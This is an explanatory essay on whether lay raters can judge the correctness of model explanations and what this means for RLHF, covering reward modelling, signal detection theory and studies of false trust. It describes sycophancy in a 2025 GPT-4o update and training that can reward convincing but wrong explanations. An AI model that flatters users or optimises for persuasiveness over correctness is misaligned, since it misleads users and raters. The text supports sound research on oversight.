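# Can people without expertise judge whether a model's explanation is correct, and what does this mean for training on human feedback?

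## How ratings of explanations become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Many of these answers are explanations: text in which a model gives reasons for an answer or an account of how something works. An explanation is correct if its claims are true and its reasons support its conclusion. It is plausible if a given reader finds it believable. A reader who does not know the subject can easily meet one without the other. (Whether an explanation also reveals the model's inner computation is a different question.)

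In an invented example, a rater with no medical training compares two answers to the question "Why is it dangerous to take this antibiotic with my blood thinner?" The first answer is that the antibiotic slows down the liver enzyme that breaks down the blood thinner, so the blood thinner builds up. The second is that the antibiotic speeds the enzyme up, so the blood thinner breaks down faster into fragments that thin the blood even more. Both answers are fluent, mention an enzyme and a risk of bleeding, and end with the same sensible advice to call a pharmacist. The first is right, but the rater has to choose one with nothing to check either against.

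A lay rater is a person who rates answers on a subject without the knowledge needed to check them unaided. The ground truth is the right answer, as established independently of the rater. The rater's judgment goes into the training data whether or not it matches the ground truth.

### From a click to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI used this procedure to turn GPT-3, a model that could only continue text, into InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. First, contractors wrote example answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then the team sampled several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked four to nine at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

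On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The link between the number and the click is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and at two points higher it is about 88%. Training uses the same formula to infer scores from raters' choices. For each pair, it adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise the score of the answer the rater chose and lower the score of the other. The adjustment is larger when the reward model had given that choice a lower probability. Suppose seven raters in ten pick the wrong account of the drug interaction. The best-fitting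 scores then put the wrong account about 0.85 points above the right one (the natural logarithm of 7/3).

The zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary, because adding ten to every score changes no prediction about which answer raters will choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the method, notes that pairwise choices can therefore identify only differences in reward. A high score means that raters would probably choose the answer over some other answer to the same prompt, but both answers could be wrong.

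The formula also makes assumptions about the raters. It gives each answer one score, and the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores, so raters who generally prefer A to B and B to C must also generally prefer A to C. It treats a pharmacist and a passer-by as draws from the same distribution, with no term for how much either of them knows. It models disagreement between raters as random noise, which matters most when the scores are close. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) specifies a Gumbel distribution for this noise and calls the model "correctly specified" only when the real choice probabilities follow the formula.

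Human preferences mostly don't fit the assumptions behind a reward model, at least not exactly. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert notes that preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the choice is complex. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects to using a single reward, because annotators differ from one another. Pooling more annotators doesn't solve this. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a pooled score reflects the sampling scheme and the fitting method as well as the people, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

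The formula has no term for whether an explanation is correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward, r, as standing for "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using". If raters choose by tone rather than correctness, r tracks tone, and it can fit their choices just as well as if they had chosen by correctness.

Last comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (Ouyang and colleagues used one called proximal policy optimisation, PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Leaving out an optional term that mixes in ordinary text prediction, the quantity it maximises is the average of

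r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability of that answer under the model in training, and π₀(y|x) its probability under the earlier model, which was trained only to imitate the contractors. The second term penalizes drift from that earlier model, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those the raters saw, and a language model trained hard enough to maximize the score will produce answers that score well for bad reasons. The penalty limits how far the model moves but does not make the scores more accurate.

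Newer methods use different algorithms, and some fit the language model to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, they still aim to reduce pairwise preferences to a single reward and shift the model towards outputs with higher reward.

### Who or what does the rating

The ratings originally came from paid annotators. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. They did not list knowledge of medicine or any other subject among the test's aims. The contractors' instructions covered truthfulness, but when the criteria conflicted during training, the team prioritized helpfulness to the user. Any two contractors agreed on 72.6% of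 comparisons, close to the 73% agreement among researchers comparing summaries in an earlier project. This agreement doesn't show that the ratings were correct, because raters who all believed the same wrong account of the antibiotic would also agree.

The rating form can also hide a rater's uncertainty. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated into 2026, describes an eight-point scale from early work on Anthropic's Claude models that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with no midpoint. A rater who cannot tell which answer is better has no way to record that. Developers then usually reduce the rating to a winner and a loser before training, so a guess counts as much as a confident judgment. Lambert also notes that the winning answer is often not correct, only preferred to the one it was compared with.

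Ordinary users supply a second stream of ratings, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down or by choosing between two answers in a chat window. These ratings are easy to collect, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually doesn't already know the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had started to flatter users and validate their doubts. A small trial before launch, in which users seemed to like the model, had not caught the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. Because those changes were made together, the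 episode doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings.

Expert raters would help, since a pharmacist could quickly settle the invented case, but they cost more and there are fewer of them. Developers also usually collect human labels in advance, so the labels apply to an older version of the model than the one being trained. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that training in areas where a program cannot easily check the outcome, such as the design of scientific experiments, relies substantially on expert labels, ratings by other language models, or both.

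Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces a person's ratings with a language model's. The developer asks a model which of two answers is better, often giving it a list of written principles or a task-specific marking scheme (a rubric). In *Lecture 7*, of the same course, Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs between $1 and more than $10, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent, and reports that AI feedback has become the default. He also gives a rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. "Low bias" is a fair description of human ratings if the target is what people prefer, but the ratings may be quite biased if the target is whether an explanation is correct. Lambert's textbook lists several possible biases, including preferences for flattery, length and certain kinds of formatting.

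Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses automatic checks instead of opinions. A program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives the reward if the result is right. A wrong number fails this check however fluent the explanation is. But the program usually checks only the result, not the reasoning. In the antibiotic case, both answers correctly conclude that the combination is dangerous and may cause bleeding, so a program that checked only the conclusion would give full reward to both, including the one with the false mechanism.

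### Where people still decide

RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides this later training into imitation of example answers, preference training and training with verifiable rewards. He places RLHF under preference training and describes it as mostly affecting style. If RLHF affected only style, it would hardly matter that raters don't know pharmacology.

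Developers still use human ratings, though. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, the company engages workers through data platforms to improve its models by "preference selection". Lambert reports that leading developers treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also cites research in which the best mixture of human and AI ratings sent most comparisons to AI judges and the hard ones to people. People also check AI judges against human labels, so human judgement affects the reward indirectly even when no person rates the individual answer. The share of the signal that comes from each source is not public for any current model. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process.

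People or AI models have to judge whatever a program cannot check, which includes most explanations in ordinary prose. Lambert's lecture lists "Which explanation is clearer?" alongside "Which poem is better?" as questions with no right answer, where preference has to stand in for correctness. That is reasonable for clarity. But a rater who compares two explanations records a single preference that covers everything about them, including claims that do have a right answer, such as whether the antibiotic slows the enzyme or speeds it up.

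### The argument, and the hope

The worry about training on such clicks comes down to four steps:

1. Lay raters often cannot tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one.
2. Their errors lean towards features that a model can produce, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the reader.
3. Training rewards those features.
4. So training can make explanations more convincing without making them more correct.

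Steps 1 to 3 are claims about people and training runs, and any of them could be wrong. The case for RLHF has always rested on the opposite of step 1. Lambert writes that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. That is true of a poem, or of a recipe the rater can cook. It is less clear for the blood thinner, where telling which of the two accounts is right takes much the same knowledge as writing the right one. To know how often lay raters fail, and on what kinds of subject, we need measurements of how reliably they judge.

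The second step matters more than it seems to, because a consistent bias in lay ratings pushes the model in a particular direction, whereas random guesses would only add noise. As for the third step, a developer can use other signals to counteract raters' preferences. According to OpenAI, its "primary reward signal" had been doing this until the update weakened it.

InstructGPT looks like a counterexample, because it became more truthful after learning from contractors who were not chosen for their expertise. On tasks such as summarising a given text, where the answer should contain only information from the source, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This result is a good reason to keep the word "can" in the conclusion of step 4. But raters of a summary have the source text, so a careful reader can catch an invented detail without special knowledge. The gain came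 where lay raters were best placed to judge, so it gives little reason to expect the same improvement in explanations about enzymes.

Raters may still judge well if someone shows them the right evidence. Suppose a second model adds a note to the invented case: "The second answer implies that the level of blood thinner in the body falls. The leaflet for the antibiotic says that it rises." The rater still knows no pharmacology, but now only has to check one line of the leaflet. Critiques written by models, debates between two models, and procedures that split a hard judgement into easy ones are all based on this hope. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, because they are meant to let people supervise systems on tasks that they could not evaluate unaided. But the note is also fluent text written by a model. An equally confident note could attack the first answer, and a rater who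 did not open the leaflet would again be unable to tell which answer was right.

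## What it means to judge an explanation reliably

A rater who prefers the second account of the drug interaction records a single choice, which could express at least four different opinions. The rater may think the account is correct, or may only find it plausible. The rater may have found it more helpful, perhaps because it used shorter words. Or the account may match something the rater already believed, for example that antibiotics make other medicines wear off faster. Only the first opinion is about whether the explanation is true, and the recorded choice doesn't show which opinion the rater held.

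People who rate correctness and usefulness separately can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) asked nine experts and eleven lay people to rate explanations of an AI system's loan and diabetes predictions, some from fixed templates and some from a language model. On a five-point scale, the experts rated the templates higher for factual correctness (4.5 against 3.8) and the language model higher for usefulness (4.2 against 2.9). When asked which answer they preferred, both groups chose the language model's more often. The experts' overall preference therefore matched their ratings of usefulness rather than correctness, and RLHF usually collects overall preferences.

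Readers can also mistake helpfulness for correctness. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had high-school graduates judge a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Some participants saw the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before it answers. When these participants said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time. The published percentages imply that only about 55% of those answers were correct.

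### Hard cases

An explanation can reach the right answer and still be incorrect. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 step-by-step solutions that three leading models wrote to 79 hard physics questions, and labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. In 24 solutions, the answer was right but the working contained an error. One of these questions asked in part whether one of a violin's resonance frequencies moves up or down when a mute is on the bridge. The model's answer, "down", is right because the mute adds mass, but the reason it gave was that the amplitude falls. Amplitude is a different quantity from frequency, so this reason doesn't support the answer.

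Only two of the 24 errors were failures of the main argument. Eight were in lines of thought that the model dropped or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that didn't affect the answer. Researchers have to decide in advance whether a solution with only these lesser errors counts as incorrect. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false claim against a solution, even one made while exploring, but did not count a missing proof. Their rule therefore makes a rater wrong for accepting a solution with a repaired slip, a judgment that would be correct under a looser rule.

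A simplification can be true and still mislead. Suppose a third answer to the antibiotic question says only, "The antibiotic makes your blood thinner stronger." This is correct by the definition used here, but a reader may think the two pills react with each other and conclude that taking them a few hours apart would be safe. It wouldn't be, because the antibiotic acts on the enzyme. Asking raters whether the sentence is true won't expose this misunderstanding, but asking them whether spacing out the pills would help might.

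Feustel and colleagues ran into a related problem with charts they had simplified for lay readers by flipping an axis so that the bars pointed towards the "good" prediction. Despite instructions, the language model sometimes used the usual meaning of the colours and so explained the charts wrongly. The experts rated its explanations of these charts 2.35 out of 5 for correctness.

Readers may also be unable to follow a correct explanation. A pharmacist might phrase the first account of the interaction as, "The antibiotic inhibits CYP2C9 and so reduces the clearance of warfarin." A lay rater might mark this down as unclear, which is fair as a rating of helpfulness but isn't evidence about whether the explanation is true. Another might mark it up because it sounds expert. Palod and colleagues recruited people with some school science because, they argue, "every explanation is equally opaque"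 to readers without it.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

If a rater judges only whether explanations are correct, two rates describe the rater's record. The first is the share of correct explanations the rater accepts, and the second is the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect explanations the rater accepts. Both are needed, because a rater can get a perfect score on the first by accepting everything and on the second by rejecting everything.

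Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, turns these rates into two other numbers. It assumes that each explanation gives the rater an overall impression of soundness. Correct explanations give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the rater accepts every explanation whose impression falls above some line. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is where the rater puts the line. If H is the acceptance rate for correct explanations and F the false acceptance rate, then

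d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell correct from incorrect explanations. A negative c means the rater leans towards accepting. The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, which is a simplification. The sign of c depends on what counts as the signal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI overseers, treats the flaw as the signal, so a negative c there means the overseer leans towards rejecting.

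A single accuracy score mixes these two numbers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models to judge answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation attached. The rate at which the models rejected wrong answers was 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points lower with explanations. Their accuracy fell by less than two points, because they also accepted more of the right answers. The average criterion moved towards acceptance, while average d′ did not clearly change.

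People's criteria can shift in the same way. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a theme was present in word puzzles. People who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people who worked alone, though overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Those who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart (a higher d′) but no more cautious (the same criterion). Because participants judged puzzles rather than explanations, the result is only suggestive for expert raters.

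Calculating d′ can also change how we interpret a result. Palod and colleagues conclude that only explanations arguing both for and against an answer improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their acceptance rates give a d′ of about 0.54 for those explanations and about 0.57 for reasoning traces, compared with 0.16 when people saw the answer alone. So people told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with either kind of help, and differed mainly in how readily they accepted the answer. With 25 people in each condition, even the gap from 0.16 could be partly due to chance.

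### Why accuracy looks best where errors are rare

Suppose a rater accepts 90% of correct explanations and 70% of incorrect ones. Then z(H) is about 1.28 and z(F) about 0.52, which gives a d′ of about 0.76 and a c of about −0.90. This rater has some ability to discriminate and a strong lean towards accepting. The rater's accuracy depends on how many of the explanations are correct in the first place:

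| | 50% of explanations are correct | 90% of explanations are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's accuracy | 60% | 84% |
| Incorrect explanations that the rater accepts | 70% | 70% |
| Accepted explanations that are incorrect | 44% | 8% |
| Accuracy of someone who accepts everything | 50% | 90% |

The rater is equally good at judging explanations in both columns. Accuracy rises by 24 points in the second column only because there are fewer incorrect explanations for the rater to misjudge. Someone who accepted every explanation in that column without reading it would be more accurate than the rater.

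A more careful rater can look worse when measured by accuracy. Someone with the same d′ and a neutral criterion would accept about 65% of correct explanations and 35% of incorrect ones. That rater would catch more than twice as many errors, but would be only 65% accurate when nine explanations in ten are correct.

The third row of the table shows what Palod and colleagues call "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Users have good reason to care about it, but it also depends on the proportion of wrong answers in the study, so it is not comparable between studies where that proportion differs.

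Leaning towards acceptance can be the right strategy for a rater. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out that the best criterion depends on how common the signal is and how serious each kind of mistake is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people taking advice from an AI system, and finds that leaning towards acceptance helps when the system is more accurate than the person. If 90% of explanations are correct and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a rater with a d′ of 0.76 gets the highest accuracy by accepting over 99% of the incorrect ones. The neutral criterion becomes the best one only if accepting an error is nine times as serious as rejecting a correct explanation. A developer who pays raters for accuracy on mostly correct material therefore gives them an incentive to stop looking for errors.

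The table also keeps the false acceptance rate at 70% when errors become rare, but the real rate may rise. When people search images for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, they miss a larger share of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and describes the effect as mainly a shift in the criterion. It also notes that the effect often shrinks or disappears when people get no feedback on their answers. All this work is on images, but if it carries over to explanations, raters who come to expect few errors will accept a larger share of them.

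Many of the ratings used in RLHF are comparisons, where the criterion matters much less. A rater who sees one correct and one incorrect explanation picks the one that seems more correct. In standard signal detection theory, the chance of picking the correct one depends only on d′, and is about 70% for a d′ of 0.76. The criterion still matters when a rater decides whether to give a single answer a thumbs-up.

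### Confidence

A rater is well calibrated if judgements they make with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise for other confidence levels. Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is the ability to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. If half the explanations in a set are correct, a rater who gives each a 50% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated but gives the developer no information about which ones are correct.

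Calibration also depends on the share of explanations that are correct. If the rater in the table is 90% sure of every explanation they accept, they are close to calibrated when 90% of all explanations are correct, because 92% of those they accept are correct. When only half of all explanations are correct, 56% of those they accept are correct, and the rater is badly overconfident.

Developers can correct some miscalibration afterwards. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked workers on a medical labelling platform for the probability that a blood cell was cancerous, instead of a yes or no answer. They then used images with known answers to measure how far off the probabilities were, and adjusted the probabilities for the other images. This improved calibration and reduced errors. But this kind of adjustment moves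 a rater's probabilities up or down without changing their order, so it can correct for a badly placed criterion but can't help a rater who finds the two accounts of the antibiotic equally convincing. It also requires a record of confidence, which the comparisons used for training usually lack.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Developers often know how much their raters agree and not how often they are right. Agreement does set a limit on accuracy. Take comparisons in which exactly one of the two explanations is correct. When two raters disagree, one of them is right; when they agree, they are both right or both wrong. At the 72.6% agreement of InstructGPT's contractors, the average accuracy of two raters can be at most 86.3%, but it could be as low as 13.7%. (Many of InstructGPT's comparisons had no single right answer, so this is only an illustration of the arithmetic.)

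Adding raters doesn't solve the problem if they tend to make the same mistakes. In data that Epping and colleagues analysed, individuals missed 51.1% of cancerous cells on average when these made up only 10% of the images, and majority votes missed even more.

Agreement is also lowest on the judgements that matter most for explanations. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators checked 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the working contained an error, but only 43% on which step was the first wrong one. Feustel and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their experts reached 0.56 on usefulness but 0.02 on factual correctness, and their lay raters reached 0.42 and 0.04. The correctness figures were this low even though the calculation used only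 the three most consistent raters in each group. A developer who chose rating questions for high agreement would therefore ask about usefulness rather than factual correctness.

### What a study needs

Researchers need ground truth to measure any of these rates except agreement, and establishing it takes work. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or physically unsound. A rater who correctly rejected one of those answers would have been marked wrong. Reasoning is harder to label than answers. For 16 of the 24 solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning, the lead author had to decide the label.

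A study also needs enough incorrect explanations. If only ten of a test's 100 explanations are wrong, a rater who accepts seven of those ten could have an underlying false acceptance rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Palod and colleagues therefore gave each participant four problems that the model had answered correctly and four that it had answered wrongly. Companies can do something similar during ordinary labelling. The platform that Epping and colleagues studied mixes items with known answers into the work and uses them to score people. The mix also affects how people label. When half of the known items were cancerous instead of a fifth, workers missed fewer of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images.

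The incorrect explanations can contain either mistakes that models made or errors that researchers planted. Planted errors are easier to produce in quantity, and the researchers know where they are. But Yeadon and colleagues point out that planted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make. A rater who catches a wrong number planted in an otherwise sound explanation may still accept a model's own mistake when the rest of the explanation is consistent with it.

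## How well people without expertise detect wrong explanations

When lay readers cannot check a model's answer, they are only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In two experiments that recorded acceptance directly, they accepted 47% to 65% of wrong answers, depending on what they had read alongside the answer. They do much better when an error contradicts something else in the text, or something they can work out or look up.

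### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod and colleagues chose high-school graduates who could follow an explanation of an exam problem but mostly could not solve it themselves. Participants lost 25 cents of a possible bonus for each answer they misjudged, so they had a reason to think before judging.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A second model wrote the arguments after the first had answered, so they were not a record of how the first model reached its answer.

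| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The last column shows discrimination, or how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right. Their figures support this only in part. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so neither helped people catch wrong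 answers.

Participants who read arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often, 47% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the answer. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference is about seven judgments and could easily be due to chance. Before each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. On the problems they said they could not solve, which matter most here, people who read both sides did no better than people who read the full trace, judging 57% of the answers correctly compared with 59%. People who saw only the answer judged 47% correctly.

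An older fact-checking experiment also tested arguments for and against. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a data set of statements that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool other people. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them false. One group saw only the claims and was right 59% of the time. A second group also saw an explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), which included its verdict, and was right 74% of the time. A third group saw ten Wikipedia passages instead and was right 73% of the time, but took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the group that saw explanations.

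The explanations look good on these averages partly because ChatGPT had reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. People were right 87% of the time when they read a correct explanation, but only 35% of the time when they read an incorrect one, which is worse than chance. They therefore accepted 65% of the incorrect verdicts. These rates give a d′ of about 0.74. If ChatGPT had been right on only half of the claims, people who read its explanations would have been right about 61% of the time, compared with about two-thirds for people who read the Wikipedia passages.

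A fourth group read ChatGPT's best case for each claim next to its best case against. This made them less likely to follow a wrong explanation, as in the study by Palod and colleagues, but they were not significantly more accurate than the group given the passages. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Together the two studies make it plausible that reading both sides makes lay readers more cautious, but the evidence that it improves their accuracy more than other forms of help is weak.

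### Trivia, medicine, code and charts

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the models' default explanations. Some groups read answers to multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects, and another read answers to trivia questions. The researchers chose questions for which model confidence ranged from low to high, and the models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

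The researchers measured discrimination by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The participants scored between 59% and 60% with all three models (a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4), while the models' own probabilities for their answers scored between 75% and 78%. These probabilities therefore held a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but people who read the explanations picked up very little of it.

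After reading the model's answer to each exam question, participants also gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions, so they would have scored higher by always choosing the model's answer. The models in this experiment are several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier for a lay reader to spot.

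Results in medicine are similar. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked non-experts to rate answers to medical questions, some from doctors and some from an AI model. Participants could not reliably tell the two apart. They rated the model's more accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and its less accurate answers about as highly as the doctors'. The higher ratings for the more accurate answers suggest that participants noticed some of the difference in quality, but not enough to rate the less accurate answers below the doctors'.

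Readers with relevant skills miss errors too. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with people's answers on the website Stack Overflow. The programmers overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, citing their thoroughness and good writing.

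Feustel and colleagues had experts and lay people rate the correctness of the same explanations on the same scale, which none of these other studies did. The experts rated the language model's explanations clearly below the templates, but the lay people rated them slightly above, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.6. They describe this as lay people finding the model more accurate, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.42). The data do suggest that lay people did not see a gap that the experts saw.

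Even this result needs some caution, because the few lay raters came from the researchers' personal networks, and the experts agreed so little on correctness that their marks are a poor stand-in for ground truth. The result also varied by type of explanation. For the charts that the model sometimes read backwards, the lay raters too gave the model's explanations a lower mark than the templates, 3.3 compared with 3.9. The researchers don't think the raters had spotted the errors. They suggest that the model's explanations were harder to follow because, unlike the templates, they didn't refer to the chart on the screen. The lay raters still preferred the model's explanations of these charts overall.

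### What readers go by when they cannot check

Readers who cannot judge an explanation's content have to rely on other cues. Steyvers and colleagues tested two, length and stated confidence, in a second experiment with 179 people. They had the models rewrite their explanations in nine versions. Each version opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and it was long (typically 64 to 115 words), was short (24 to 34 words), or gave only the answer and the model's confidence, without reasons.

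In this experiment, longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who read a long explanation gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one in 54% of pairs, compared with 57% for people who read no reasons. Palod and colleagues found that explanations did help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones a little, perhaps because their participants knew enough science to follow part of the argument, so the question is not settled. Neither study suggests that longer explanations are safer.

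Stated confidence had an even clearer effect. People trusted an answer less when the model expressed doubt and more when it expressed certainty. This is sensible unless the wording is a poor guide to accuracy, which it was by design in this experiment, since every question appeared with all three levels of certainty. The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, for instance where "I am not sure" came with an answer to which the model had assigned a low probability. In those cases people's discrimination and calibration both improved. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because people who know that an answer is doubtful still don't know which other answer is right.

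The effect of fluency is harder to isolate, but readers mention it when researchers ask. In the fact-checking experiment, many of the workers who followed ChatGPT's verdicts wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the Wikipedia passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others wrote that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. The workers also spent about as long on incorrect explanations as on correct ones, so the errors don't seem to have slowed them down. In the study by Feustel and colleagues, some participants said that a well-phrased but flawed explanation felt more helpful than a correct but dry one.

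In 2012, Scharrer and colleagues gave lay readers short medical texts in an easy or a difficult version. The easy version made readers more inclined to agree with the text's claim and more confident that they could judge it without asking an expert. This added confidence is a problem for RLHF because raters rightly reward clear writing, but they can wrongly assume that if a sentence is easy to read, they can easily judge whether it is true.

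Technical vocabulary can mislead readers by making a text sound as though someone has already checked it. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some of which included a phrase about brain scans that had no bearing on the logic. Lay readers and students taking a neuroscience course found explanations with the irrelevant phrase more satisfying, especially when the explanations were bad. Neuroscience experts were not misled. Without the phrase, lay readers could tell good explanations from bad ones fairly well, so they were able to follow the reasoning, but the phrase made the flaws harder to notice.

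These cues work on readers partly because people are poor judges of how much they have understood. In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out, step by step, how each one works. People rated their understanding lower after trying. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it stronger for explanations of how things work than for facts or procedures. Someone who reads an account of how a liver enzyme clears a drug usually doesn't have to reproduce it, and so keeps the feeling of having understood it.

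Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped, which gives a rough measure of whether they felt they understood it. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided explanations had helped, which a different model had written afterwards, but only 57% of the reasoning traces, which came from the model that gave the answer. When participants said that a trace had not helped, they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly, compared with 56% judged correctly when they said that it had helped. The published figures imply that 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with about 45% of those with helpful ones. Confusion was therefore a weak sign that an answer was wrong, and it would stop being one if the model learned to write every trace clearly, whether or not the answer was right.

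*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research indicating that people may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is trustworthy, before they consider its content. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations of energy forecasts raised judges' confidence without improving accuracy, and that the presence of text mattered rather than its content. The judges were language models standing in for lay readers, so this is at most a hint about people.

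### Errors that lay readers catch

Lay readers do not accept whatever a model writes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in solutions written by GPT-5 and asked 50 people from university classes to find them. The tasks were arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles, and factual questions that came with the texts needed to answer them. Each participant saw one problem six times, with the solution in a different format each time. Some of the solutions contained an error and the others were correct.

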